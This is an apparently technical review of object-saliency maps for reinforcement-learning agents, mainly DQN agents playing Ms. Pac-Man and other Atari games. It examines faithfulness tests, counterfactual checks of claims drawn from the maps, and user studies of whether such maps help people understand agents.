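If the network's predictions are inaccurate, an object's score may not reflect how much the object matters in the game. Iyer and colleagues mention that DQN substantially overestimates Q-values in some games. Uniform overestimation doesn't affect the scores, because adding 5 to every prediction leaves the differences between them unchanged, but errors that depend on the object do distort the scores.

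Suppose training has left the network unable to recognise the ghost in the corridor, so it predicts 10.5 for left and 12 for right whether or not the ghost is there. The agent goes right, and the ghost's score for that action is 12 − 12 = 0. This score correctly explains the behaviour, because the ghost had no effect on the choice, but it is badly wrong as a description of the game, where the ghost reduces the true return for going right from 12 to 8. The map therefore doesn't distinguish a dangerous ghost that the network fails to recognise from a harmless one.

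The network might instead have learned to associate ghosts with higher reward, and predict 13 for going right with the ghost in view. The ghost would then score +1 and count as a "good" object, even though it lowers the agent's actual return by 4.

In both cases the score still helps to explain the action, because a DQN agent acts on its predictions even when they are wrong. In an actor-critic agent, the critic doesn't choose the actions, so a map of its output could show that a ghost raises the predicted value even though the actor moves away from it.

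An analyst can find such errors by saving the game at the moment in question, letting the agent play on from there many times, and averaging the discounted returns, with rewards scaled as they were in training. If the network predicts 12 for going right and the average is 8, the prediction is wrong for this scene. The analyst should test scenes with the ghost and similar scenes without it, because the network's errors may occur only when a particular object is present.

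## Do the scores hold up when they are tested?

An object score records what the network predicted for two particular pictures, so in that narrow sense it can't be wrong. It needs testing when a reader takes it to mean more, such as that the highest-scoring object matters most to the agent, or that a ghost's score shows the agent has learned to avoid ghosts. Researchers call a saliency map *faithful* if it highlights the parts of the picture that the network's output depends on. Some tests alter the picture or the network, while others alter the game to check an explanation that someone has drawn from the map.

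### Deleting the most important pixels first

Sundar compared object saliency with four other methods, using a deletion test that Samek and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. The test ranks the pixels by their importance on the map. It then overwrites a 9 by 9 square around the most important pixel, runs the network, moves on to the next pixel, and so on. If the map is faithful, the network's preference for its chosen action should collapse within a few steps. The result is the "area over the perturbation curve":

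AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] ⟩

Here xₖ is the picture after k deletions, k runs from 0 to the total number of deletions L, and the angle brackets mean an average over frames. For f, Sundar used the softmax value of the chosen action, so the test measures how deletions affect the choice between actions rather than the predicted return.

The corridor example illustrates this, using whole objects instead of squares. The agent goes left, which starts with a share of 0.88. We assume that the objects' effects on the Q-values are additive.

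| Order of deletion | Share after one | After two | After three | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry, pellet, ghost (by object score) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Ghost, pellet, cherry (by fall in margin) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The average over all six possible orders is 0.49, so the object scores do worse than chance here. They rank the cherry first, although it has no effect on the choice.

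Sundar ran the test on every frame after the idle opening steps of one Ms. Pac-Man episode, played by a fully trained DQN agent. Object saliency had the highest AOPC. A method that searches for the smallest area whose deletion changes the output most did about as well in the first steps of the test. Two gradient methods fell below zero midway through, meaning their deletions had made the network favour its action more. GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer, came last.

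The corridor shows that object scores can fail this test, so first place is some evidence that high-scoring objects also affected the agent's choices. But the test favors methods that, like object scoring, work by deletion, because it also deletes things and measures the effect. If a patch confuses the network, as the grey square over the ghost did, that effect will count as importance in both the map and the test. A gradient map can accurately show the effect of slight changes in brightness and still do badly, because the test makes large changes. The two leading methods both work by deletion, which fits this explanation.

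The object maps may also have beaten the gradient maps because they outline the objects. Deleting a square centred on any pellet removes the pellet, but deleting one centred on a stray background pixel often removes nothing. So a map that gave objects random scores might have beaten the gradient maps too. Sundar's baseline doesn't rule this out, because it deleted pixels in random order and most pixels in a maze are background. Deleting objects in random order would have shown whether the scores add anything to the outlines.

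Deletion tests have given unstable results for image classifiers too. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a method can do well when the test deletes the most important pixels first but badly when it deletes the least important first. The paper also reports that occlusion is among the methods that often score higher. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them and which output the test measures. An analyst has to make the same choices when computing an object score, so the test isn't an independent check on those choices.

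### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in 2018, which replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change beyond recognition. Huber and colleagues applied this check to five removal-based methods, on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite.

| Method | Part of the picture changed | Score |
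|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | one square patch at a time | fall in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues) | one blurred circle at a time | squared change in all the Q-values |
| SARFA | one circle at a time, black or blurred | change in the choice between actions |
| RISE | about half the picture at once, many times over | average Q-value when the pixel is visible |
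| LIME | random combinations of regions of similar colour | weight of the region in a linear model fitted to the results |

They randomised the output layer first, then the layer before it, and so on back to the input. After each step they drew a new map and measured its similarity to the original in three ways: by pixel ranking, local structure and edge direction. They did this for 1,000 observations from each game.

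Most of the methods passed. Noise sensitivity was the exception, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer turns the network's internal activity into Q-values. Huber and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the blurred circles with black ones, which made hardly any difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action rather than every action, which made the maps depend far more on the learned weights.

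Simple algebra suggests a reason. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer's activity, h, by a weight matrix, W. If blurring an area changes h by Δh, the noise sensitivity score is ½|WΔh|², which tends to be large wherever Δh is large, even when the weights are random. The change in one action's Q-value is w_a·Δh, where w_a is that action's row of W, and it can be positive, negative or zero depending on those weights. An object score uses one action's Q-value, so this result favours the subtraction that Iyer and colleagues chose.

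LIME failed only on the edge measure. The outlines of its regions don't depend on the network, so the edges in its maps stay in place when the weights change. Object maps would have the same problem, since the ghosts and pellets don't move either. A fair check for them would compare the objects' scores before and after the change, not their shapes.

This check can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong about which parts of the picture matter.

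### Uncovering the picture instead

Huber and colleagues used an *insertion test*, which uncovers a hidden screen 84 pixels at a time, out of 7,056, in the order given by the map. The result is the area under the curve of the network's output, which is larger if the output rises quickly. They decided against a deletion test because they considered it too similar to the way removal-based maps are made.

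They ran four versions. The cover was either black or random pixel values, and the output was either the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value for the original screen, or its *advantage*, here the Q-value minus the average over all actions. The Q-value mainly reflects the value of the scene, and the advantage reflects the choice. The best method in each case was as follows, with the result for a randomly drawn map in brackets:

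| Game | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, black: 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA, black: 1.70 (0.06) | Occlusion, grey: 2.98 (0.85) | SARFA, blur: 1.12 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, black: 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA, black: 1.22 (0.16) | Occlusion, grey: 3.54 (0.88) | SARFA, blur: 0.73 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME: 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA, black: 0.59 (0.13) | Occlusion, grey: 0.07 (−1.10) | Occlusion, grey: 1.04 (0.89) |
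| Breakout | LIME: 7.48 (2.13) | LIME: 0.71 (0.07) | LIME: −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE: 0.85 (−0.76) |

Outside Breakout, occlusion usually did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. Some results are negative because the agents gave strongly negative values to covered screens. Results also varied widely between observations. In Space Invaders, for example, grey occlusion's result was 1.04 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its lead over the random map, at 0.89, is weak evidence that it works better.

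The choice of fill mattered as much as the choice of method. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 when the test also used black, but 0.54 when the test used random values, below the 0.85 of a random map. Occlusion with grey patches showed the reverse, scoring 2.98 when the test used random values but 0.32 when it used black, below the random map's 0.53. The same method could therefore score best or do worse than a random map, depending on whether the test's fill suited the one used to make the map. Blurring is meant to avoid depending on a fill colour, but it also did well under random values and poorly under black.

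Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether the analyst wants to explain the value of the scene or the choice of action, and on which kind of change to the picture is meaningful in that game. No method in the benchmark could identify in general which part of the input was most relevant. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering an object with a black patch amounts to deleting it. With these patches, SARFA shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, and occlusion shows which mattered for the predicted value. Huber and colleagues also advise against adjusting a method by hand until its maps look reasonable, because a convincing map may not reflect what the network relies on.

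Their own settings came from a search over 4,918 combinations, scored by the same insertion test on ten observations, so the results show how well each method can do when tuned to this test. They excluded settings that took more than about three seconds per map, including single-pixel black patches, which scored 6.76 in the search against 2.33 for the two-pixel patches they used. The test picks pixels by their individual ranks, wherever they lie on the screen, which suits a map that scores each pixel separately, so the higher score doesn't show that single pixels are better units of explanation than objects.

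The benchmark does not include object saliency, but it does test occlusion, which uses the same subtraction, and a version of LIME that divides the screen with the graph-based algorithm Sundar used to find objects. In Ms. Pac-Man under black, that version of LIME scored 2.83 on the Q-value, close to occlusion, but only 0.64 on the advantage, well behind SARFA. This agrees with the corridor example, where comparing Q-values explained the prediction better than the choice. To test object scores directly, an analyst could start from an empty maze and put back whole objects in order of score.

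### Forty-six claims and three experiments

People usually draw further conclusions from which objects have high scores. Atrey and colleagues looked through 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All the claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation, such as that an agent in a racing game recognised dawn from the colour of the sky and prepared for the next race. Only three of the 46 claims were accompanied by any further experiment.

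Two of those three claims were about object saliency, and simple tests were enough to check them. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the moves it had learned. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the formation. The third claim was about Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. They let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

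Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It's unclear what observation could disprove this, since an agent that shoots at a diver might have misunderstood it, ignored it or been aiming at something behind it.

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

*{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.*

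They then change the state of the game in a way that preserves the concept and check whether the salience is preserved too. They did this for three claims of their own, with object, blur and gradient maps. Their agents used A2C, an actor-critic design without Q-values, so the maps compared logits before and after each change to the picture. Their "object saliency" is therefore related to the object score, but is closer to the choice of action than to the predicted return.

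### Does a Breakout agent aim at tunnels?

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers, where it can destroy many bricks in a row. One map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which supports a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Stated in the recommended form, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore steers the ball there.

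Atrey and colleagues shifted the pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left with the bricks, but the original salience pattern did not return. Mirroring the scene did not preserve it either. The tunnel's salience evidently depended on its position on the screen.

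This result is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises a tunnel wherever it appears. The map of the original frame could still be right, since the network's output may well have depended on that part of the screen. The test is also indirect, because it measures salience rather than where the agent sends the ball. An agent might aim at every tunnel even if tunnels are more salient in some positions than in others. Counting how often the ball enters the shifted tunnel would test the behaviour directly.

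### Does an Amidar agent use the score counter?

In Amidar, as in Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. An agent might use the score to keep track of time, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same point on the same route.

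They altered the counter in four ways and let the agent play, averaging 50 runs over the first 1,000 time steps. For each alteration, they correlated the change in reward with the change in the counter's object saliency, both relative to normal play.

| What the counter showed | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| a random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
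| one fixed number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 at first, then falling by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

All four changes reduced the agent's total reward, to different degrees, usually because it died early. But the counter's salience over time stayed close to normal. Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience does not determine behaviour, because the agent played quite differently even when the maps were nearly identical.

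The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant. They are still weak, and the largest accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact. When an agent died, the researchers set the salience to zero for the remaining steps and held the reward at its last value, so an early death changed both quantities together.

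The counter was salient, and tampering with it harmed the agent's play, so the map was right that the network used it. But the counter's salience doesn't show how the agent uses it. The map measures the effect of deleting the counter, whereas tampering changes the number it shows. Suppose the logit for left is 1 higher than the logit for right when the counter shows 120, 1 lower when it shows 900, and equal when there is no counter. An unsigned map would give the counter the same salience at 120 and at 900, even though the agent would turn in opposite directions.

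### Are nearby enemies more salient?

When Atrey and colleagues watched the Amidar maps, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. To test this, the researchers recorded the distance and object saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away.

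The effects of moving them were close to zero. The correlations between distance and salience ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. The recorded play also gave no consistent pattern. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, as the claim predicts, for another it was +0.119, and for the rest it was negligible. (The table prints −0.298 for one of these, but with 1,000 frames the accompanying p-value of 0.35 fits −0.0298.)

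Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for the blur maps, but in the recorded frames all five enemies were significantly more salient when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, of −0.126. The blur spreads over several pixels, so the salience of an enemy beside the player may include some of the player's own. Moving the enemies should have preserved that overlap, however, so it can't fully explain the difference. The samples were also smaller when the enemies were moved. Judging by the published object saliency figures, four of the enemies had only about 110 to 150 measurements each, too few to rule out a true correlation of around 0.2.

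For object saliency, the impression gained from watching was wrong, and plotting recorded frames was enough to cast doubt on it. The scores could still be right, because a network that has memorised a safe route may not need to respond to how close an enemy is, and a faithful map should then show flat scores. Huber and colleagues point out that refuting a hypothesis of this kind doesn't reveal whether the map was faulty or people misread it. To find out which, Atrey and colleagues would have had to measure whether the agent's *actions* changed when an enemy came closer. If the actions changed while the scores stayed flat, the scores would be wrong.

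### Writing a claim that can fail

These cases suggest how an analyst could turn a map into a testable claim. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man map gives a ghost in the right-hand corridor a strongly negative score for going right. This may suggest that the agent avoids ghosts, but the analyst would still need to test that.

1. Put the claim in the recommended form. Ghosts are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise an approaching ghost, which results in it turning away.
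2. Check recorded play first. If the agent enters corridors with ghosts as often as empty ones, the claim is probably false and needs no further experiment.
3. Choose changes to the game that preserve the concept, such as moving the ghost to another corridor at the same distance, or mirroring the scene.
4. Choose a change that removes the concept but leaves something similar on the screen, such as making the ghost edible.
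5. Write down in advance what should happen to the scores and to the actions, and what result would refute the claim.
6. Run the test on many scenes, including some with no ghost at all.

The analyst might predict that the agent will turn away from a dangerous ghost in at least 80 of 100 scenes, and from an edible one in no more than 20. If the agent turned away from both equally often, it would be responding to something about ghosts other than whether they are dangerous.

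Atrey and colleagues focus on step 3 and on the scores. They argue that a learned representation does not change, so its relation to the salience should not change either. This is a strong assumption, because a ghost at the same distance matters less if Ms. Pac-Man has another way out. The ghost's score should therefore sometimes change even when the agent recognises it correctly. Predicting the action as well as the score makes the result easier to interpret.

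Atrey and colleagues warn that testing an agent by repeatedly changing the scene would not work well on recurrent agents, because they can remember earlier versions of it. If the game's state can't be edited, the analyst has to edit the image instead, and it is difficult to choose what should fill the space where an object was removed.

### Tests on cars and robots

In driving, researchers have begun to use object removal as the standard for judging other methods. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used it to judge the attention weights of PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of an image. This let them delete an object without leaving a patch. They also measured how much the plan changed when they shuffled the list, which should make no difference. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more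 than 1.5 metres, limits that 99% of the changes from shuffling did not exceed.

On a straight road with one lane in each direction, attention found 98.3% of the relevant objects. At intersections it found about 85% when one object was relevant and about 48% when two were. It also picked out many irrelevant objects. On the straight road, even with the strictest setting, when attention picked out just one object, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time, perhaps because the planner tends to attend to whatever is directly ahead.

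These are the largest figures available comparing removal with a rival method, but they don't test removal itself, because the comparison treats removal as correct by definition. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a case where that definition fails. Two vehicles that each block a junction both count as irrelevant, like the two ghosts in one corridor. The threshold taken from shuffling is still worth copying, and for Ms. Pac-Man, control patches over empty corridor could supply a similar one.

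A still simpler test is to repeat the measurement, and the object rankings that Panda and colleagues made for Alpamayo 1 did poorly on it. Over three runs, fewer than 6% of the objects kept exactly the same rank, and an object's rank typically varied by almost five places, in scenes with 6 to 32 objects. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked as the most influential object. The averages for classes of objects were more sensible. Removing a red traffic light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. The researchers conclude that the patterns for classes of objects are reliable but the scores of individual objects are not. The model samples its plans randomly, so averaging more of them should help. A DQN agent doesn't have this problem, because the same two pictures always give the same score.

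An object with a large effect on the plan also doesn't necessarily make the plan more accurate. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. Among the objects with the largest effects, the size of the effect was almost unrelated to whether removing the object improved accuracy (correlation of 0.03).

For robots, researchers can check whether hiding an object makes the task fail. In *See like a Robot* (2026), the policy receives an image that records the 3D position of each visible point. Hiding the robot and the target object reduced the policy's success on eight pick-and-place tasks. As controls, the researchers moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, where the policy still succeeded 51.5% of the time, or hid an equal number of scattered pixels, where it succeeded 52.5% of the time, so the loss did not come just from hiding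 that many pixels. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses separate masks for the target, the gripper, the robot's body and the background to test whether a policy needs the regions it attends to.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a robot policy's attribution fell on irrelevant parts of the image, and report that this share predicts how well the policy performs in unfamiliar conditions. This is a demanding test, because an attribution map that matches one picture by luck is less likely to predict failures in other scenes.

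### Tests with a known answer

All these tests compare a map with other measurements of the same network, because nobody knows independently how the network reaches its output. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides a system whose workings are completely known, a software rebuild of the Atari console. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games and also supplies gradients, so a researcher can trace any pixel back to its cause.

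In a first demonstration with Space Invaders, the researchers asked which pixels depend on pushing the joystick to the right. The correct answer is the player's cannon. An ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, wrongly suggesting that the joystick has no effect on the screen. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number, so an infinitesimal push doesn't change it. A smoothed version of the gradient was nonzero only at the cannon. The failure resembles the case of the ghost whose gradient was zero even though painting it out changed the Q-value by 2, but here the researchers could prove which answer was right.

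Maier and colleagues do not yet rank explanation methods or study a trained agent. Researchers also cannot learn how an agent's network works from knowing how the console works. To get a known answer for an agent, they have to build one in, for instance by training the agent in a version of the game where the colour of a single object determines the best move. They could then confirm that the agent follows the colour and check whether that object gets the highest score. Greydanus and colleagues did something similar when they added a decisive feature to a game, and according to Maier and colleagues, that was the only case in which Greydanus's team verified its maps.

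## Do object scores help people understand an agent?

People can learn nothing from a map even when it reflects a network accurately, so researchers also have to test maps on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). Two of the studies described here gave people object scores as Iyer and colleagues define them, and the others used related maps.

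### Matching a map to a clip

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh for two tasks. In each of the first task's 20 trials, a person watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man twice. The clip ended just after an important move, such as a turn to the right. The person then saw three object maps, from before, during and after the decision, and judged whether they came from that clip. In half of the trials, the maps came from a different clip, in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently.

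People were right in 61.0% of trials on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard deviation was 14.0 points, which makes the standard error about 2.2 points, so people did clearly better than chance, but not by much. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so practice seems to help.

Two of the reported p-values are inconsistent with their test statistics. For the improvement with practice, the paper reports t(39) = 3.10 and p = 0.04, but that t corresponds to a two-tailed p of about 0.004. People also answered "match" more often when the maps really matched, for which the paper reports t(18) = 2.91 and p < 0.001, but the correct p is about 0.009. Both results remain significant at the 0.05 level.

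Iyer and colleagues also used the share of people who said "match" in each trial to separate true matches from false ones. The area under the curve was 0.81, meaning that a matching trial drew more "match" answers than a non-matching one about 81% of the time. Because pooling the answers of 40 people partly cancels out their individual mistakes, this figure doesn't measure how accurately one person can read a map.

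The task also doesn't test the scores separately from the objects' positions. An object map shows where the ghosts and remaining pellets are, and a viewer can compare those positions with the clip without looking at the shading. Showing the same outlines with shuffled scores would have revealed whether the shading helped.

### Predicting the next move

In the second task, people watched a clip that stopped just before an important move and predicted which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. Before predicting, half of them saw three ordinary screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object maps for the same three frames. Over ten trials, the map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 6 points in favour of screenshots to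 9 points in favour of maps, so the maps could still moderately help or harm predictions.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that maps and screenshots were equally helpful. They point out that the map group did as well with less context, since the maps didn't show the walls or what each object was. But everyone had watched the clip, and no group saw only the clip, so it may be that neither kind of picture helped.

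The result is also weaker than it looks. An object map explains the action with the highest Q-value, so if the last map came from the moment of decision, it already explained the move that people had to predict. They still predicted the wrong move in about four trials out of ten. The corridor example suggests why. The cherry had the highest score there, but it was equally easy to reach in either direction.

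The results differed widely between trials, which the averages don't show. Screenshots did better in trial 2 (p = 0.027), and maps did better in trials 3 (p = 0.007) and 9 (p = 0.025). None of these three results passes a standard correction for ten comparisons, which requires p below 0.005. However, the effect of the maps did vary across the trials as a whole in a separate test (p = 0.005).

In trial 9, Ms. Pac-Man was moving down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. The agent continued down. Of the people with screenshots, 75% predicted left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of the people with maps, 60% predicted down, and they pointed to the dark shapes below.

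This is the experiment's strongest evidence for object maps, because people's own sense of how to play misled them and the map contradicted it. But the scores may not explain the whole effect. The map showed the cherry only as a grey shape, which alone may have made it less tempting.

### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether maps help people find a good move themselves. Forty chess players rated 1600 to 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three maps explaining the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish. One map used SARFA, which scores how much an object affects the choice between moves.

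| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

In the paper's table, players with the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved 32 percentage points fewer puzzles than players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes those maps as "marginally better" than no map because they highlight few pieces. The introduction also gives SARFA's improvement over existing methods as nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, but no comparison in the table gives either figure.

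Puri and colleagues report no significance test with these results. If the 600 answers were divided evenly, each condition had about 150. SARFA then beat no map by roughly three standard errors, and the maps of Iyer and colleagues did worse than no map by about six. These estimates overstate the strength of the evidence, because answers from the same player or about the same puzzle are not independent, but a gap of 32 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

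Object scores can be correct and still give a poor result here. A piece like the white queen in the earlier chess example correctly gets a high score, but a player who uses that score to look for the solution will focus on the wrong piece. SARFA avoids this problem, and its map works as a hint because Stockfish's move is normally the solution.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) classify this experiment as a test of task completion and note that people can complete a task without an explanation. A player could use the hint to solve the puzzle without learning anything about how Stockfish chooses its moves.

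### Spotting an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues asked whether people with no expertise could detect an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They put "hint pixels" at the top of the Breakout screen to encode the move a strong agent would make. They trained two agents to imitate the strong agent, one with correct hints and a control with random hints. The first could read the move from the hints, while the control had to use the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

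Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of both agents, first without maps and then with maps made by blurring small areas of the screen. Each time they chose the agent with the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| The control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

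The maps had a clearer effect on a second question, about what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% of the students said that the agent with correct hints used the ball, while the same share (21 students) said that it used the hint pixels once they had seen the maps. Only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three noticed the hints without drawing the expected conclusion.

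All the students saw the videos without maps first, so some of the change may come from watching the agents a second time. The paper gives no significance test and does not report how many students switched in each direction. Still, it seems unlikely that a second viewing alone would draw so many people's attention to a few pixels at the top of the screen.

### Describing how an agent decides

The largest laboratory study involved 124 students, none of whom had taken a course in AI. Anderson and colleagues divided the students into four groups and showed them 14 decisions by the tank agent in their strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, made by removing an enemy tank or changing the properties of objects. Another saw reward bars, which split the predicted return of each action among the game's six types of reward. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all the students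 described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about the agent.

| Comparison of descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

The evidence for the maps is therefore weaker than for the bars. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

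People also learned different things from the two explanations. The agent's network predicted large penalties for damaging friends even when the agent was attacking enemies, an effect of random moves during training. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so ten out of fifteen could easily be chance, but eight out of eight is unlikely to be.

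Before seeing each explanation, people also predicted which quadrant the agent would attack. No type of explanation led to the best predictions at every decision. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both types did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both types tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong target.

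Reward bars seemed to help when the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected it to attack the tank, and 77% predicted its decision incorrectly. Of the 19 who predicted it correctly, 68% had seen reward bars. The bars may have helped by showing that none of the six types of reward concerned tanks.

Having more to read also made people run out of time more often. The group with both explanations did so on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that people who saw reward bars found the work significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps. It also explains that the maps showed the size of each change but not its sign.

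### Choosing which moments to show

A map explains one decision, so someone has to choose which decisions people see. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021) compared the effect of that choice with the effect of the maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

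The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short videos of each agent. For half of them, the videos showed randomly chosen moments. For the others, an algorithm chose varied moments with a large action margin. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, which came from a method that traces the output back through the network's layers instead of removing anything. Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, and the researchers added up points for right and wrong choices:

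| Moments shown | Score without maps | Score with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Large action margin | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Choosing better moments improved the scores significantly, both with and without maps. Adding maps did not improve them significantly, and for random moments the score was half as high with maps as without. A one-sided test for improvement gave p = 0.965. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, so the maps may have done some harm here.

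Maps slightly improved people's written descriptions of the agents when the moments were well chosen (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on what was close to Ms. Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps, and most people relied on how the agent played.

### A newer test, on goals

Towers and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents for four goals: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people scenes with explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

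| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description in words of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% |

With 400 answers for each explanation, the result for SARFA is indistinguishable from guessing. But the mistakes were systematic. For all four goals, the most common answer with a SARFA map was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from those that networks use.

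Part of the trouble may be that SARFA does not show whether an object attracts or repels the agent. Suppose one agent goes left to escape a ghost on the right, and another goes left to run into a ghost on the left. Removing the ghost gives either agent less reason to go left, so SARFA highlights it in both cases. The object score distinguishes the two cases, because the ghost lowers the first agent's predicted return and raises the second's. Signed object maps might therefore do better on this task, but Towers and colleagues did not include them.

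The study had no group that saw the scenes without any explanation, and some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. It is also unsurprising that the videos helped, since they show the agent's behaviour directly. Still, like the older studies, this one found little benefit from a map of a single decision. The results also show that SARFA's success with chess puzzles does not carry over to every task.

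### Why the results differ

Each task requires different knowledge, and an object score supplies only some of it:

| Task | What a person needs to know | What an object score provides |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next move | how the possible moves compare | effects on the value of one move |
| Solve a puzzle | which pieces make the best move work | those pieces, mixed with others that affect every move |
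| Spot a flawed agent | that the agent relies on something irrelevant | a high score for it, if it is on the list of objects |
| Identify the goal | what the agent seeks and avoids | the sign of each object's effect |

The hint pixels were easy to find with a map because people only needed to see one bright area where there should have been none. An object map would not have shown them unless the analyst had listed them as an object.

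When people see the explanation also matters. Iyer and colleagues let people study the map before they predicted the move. Anderson and colleagues showed the explanation only after the prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one. This is harder, and accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions.

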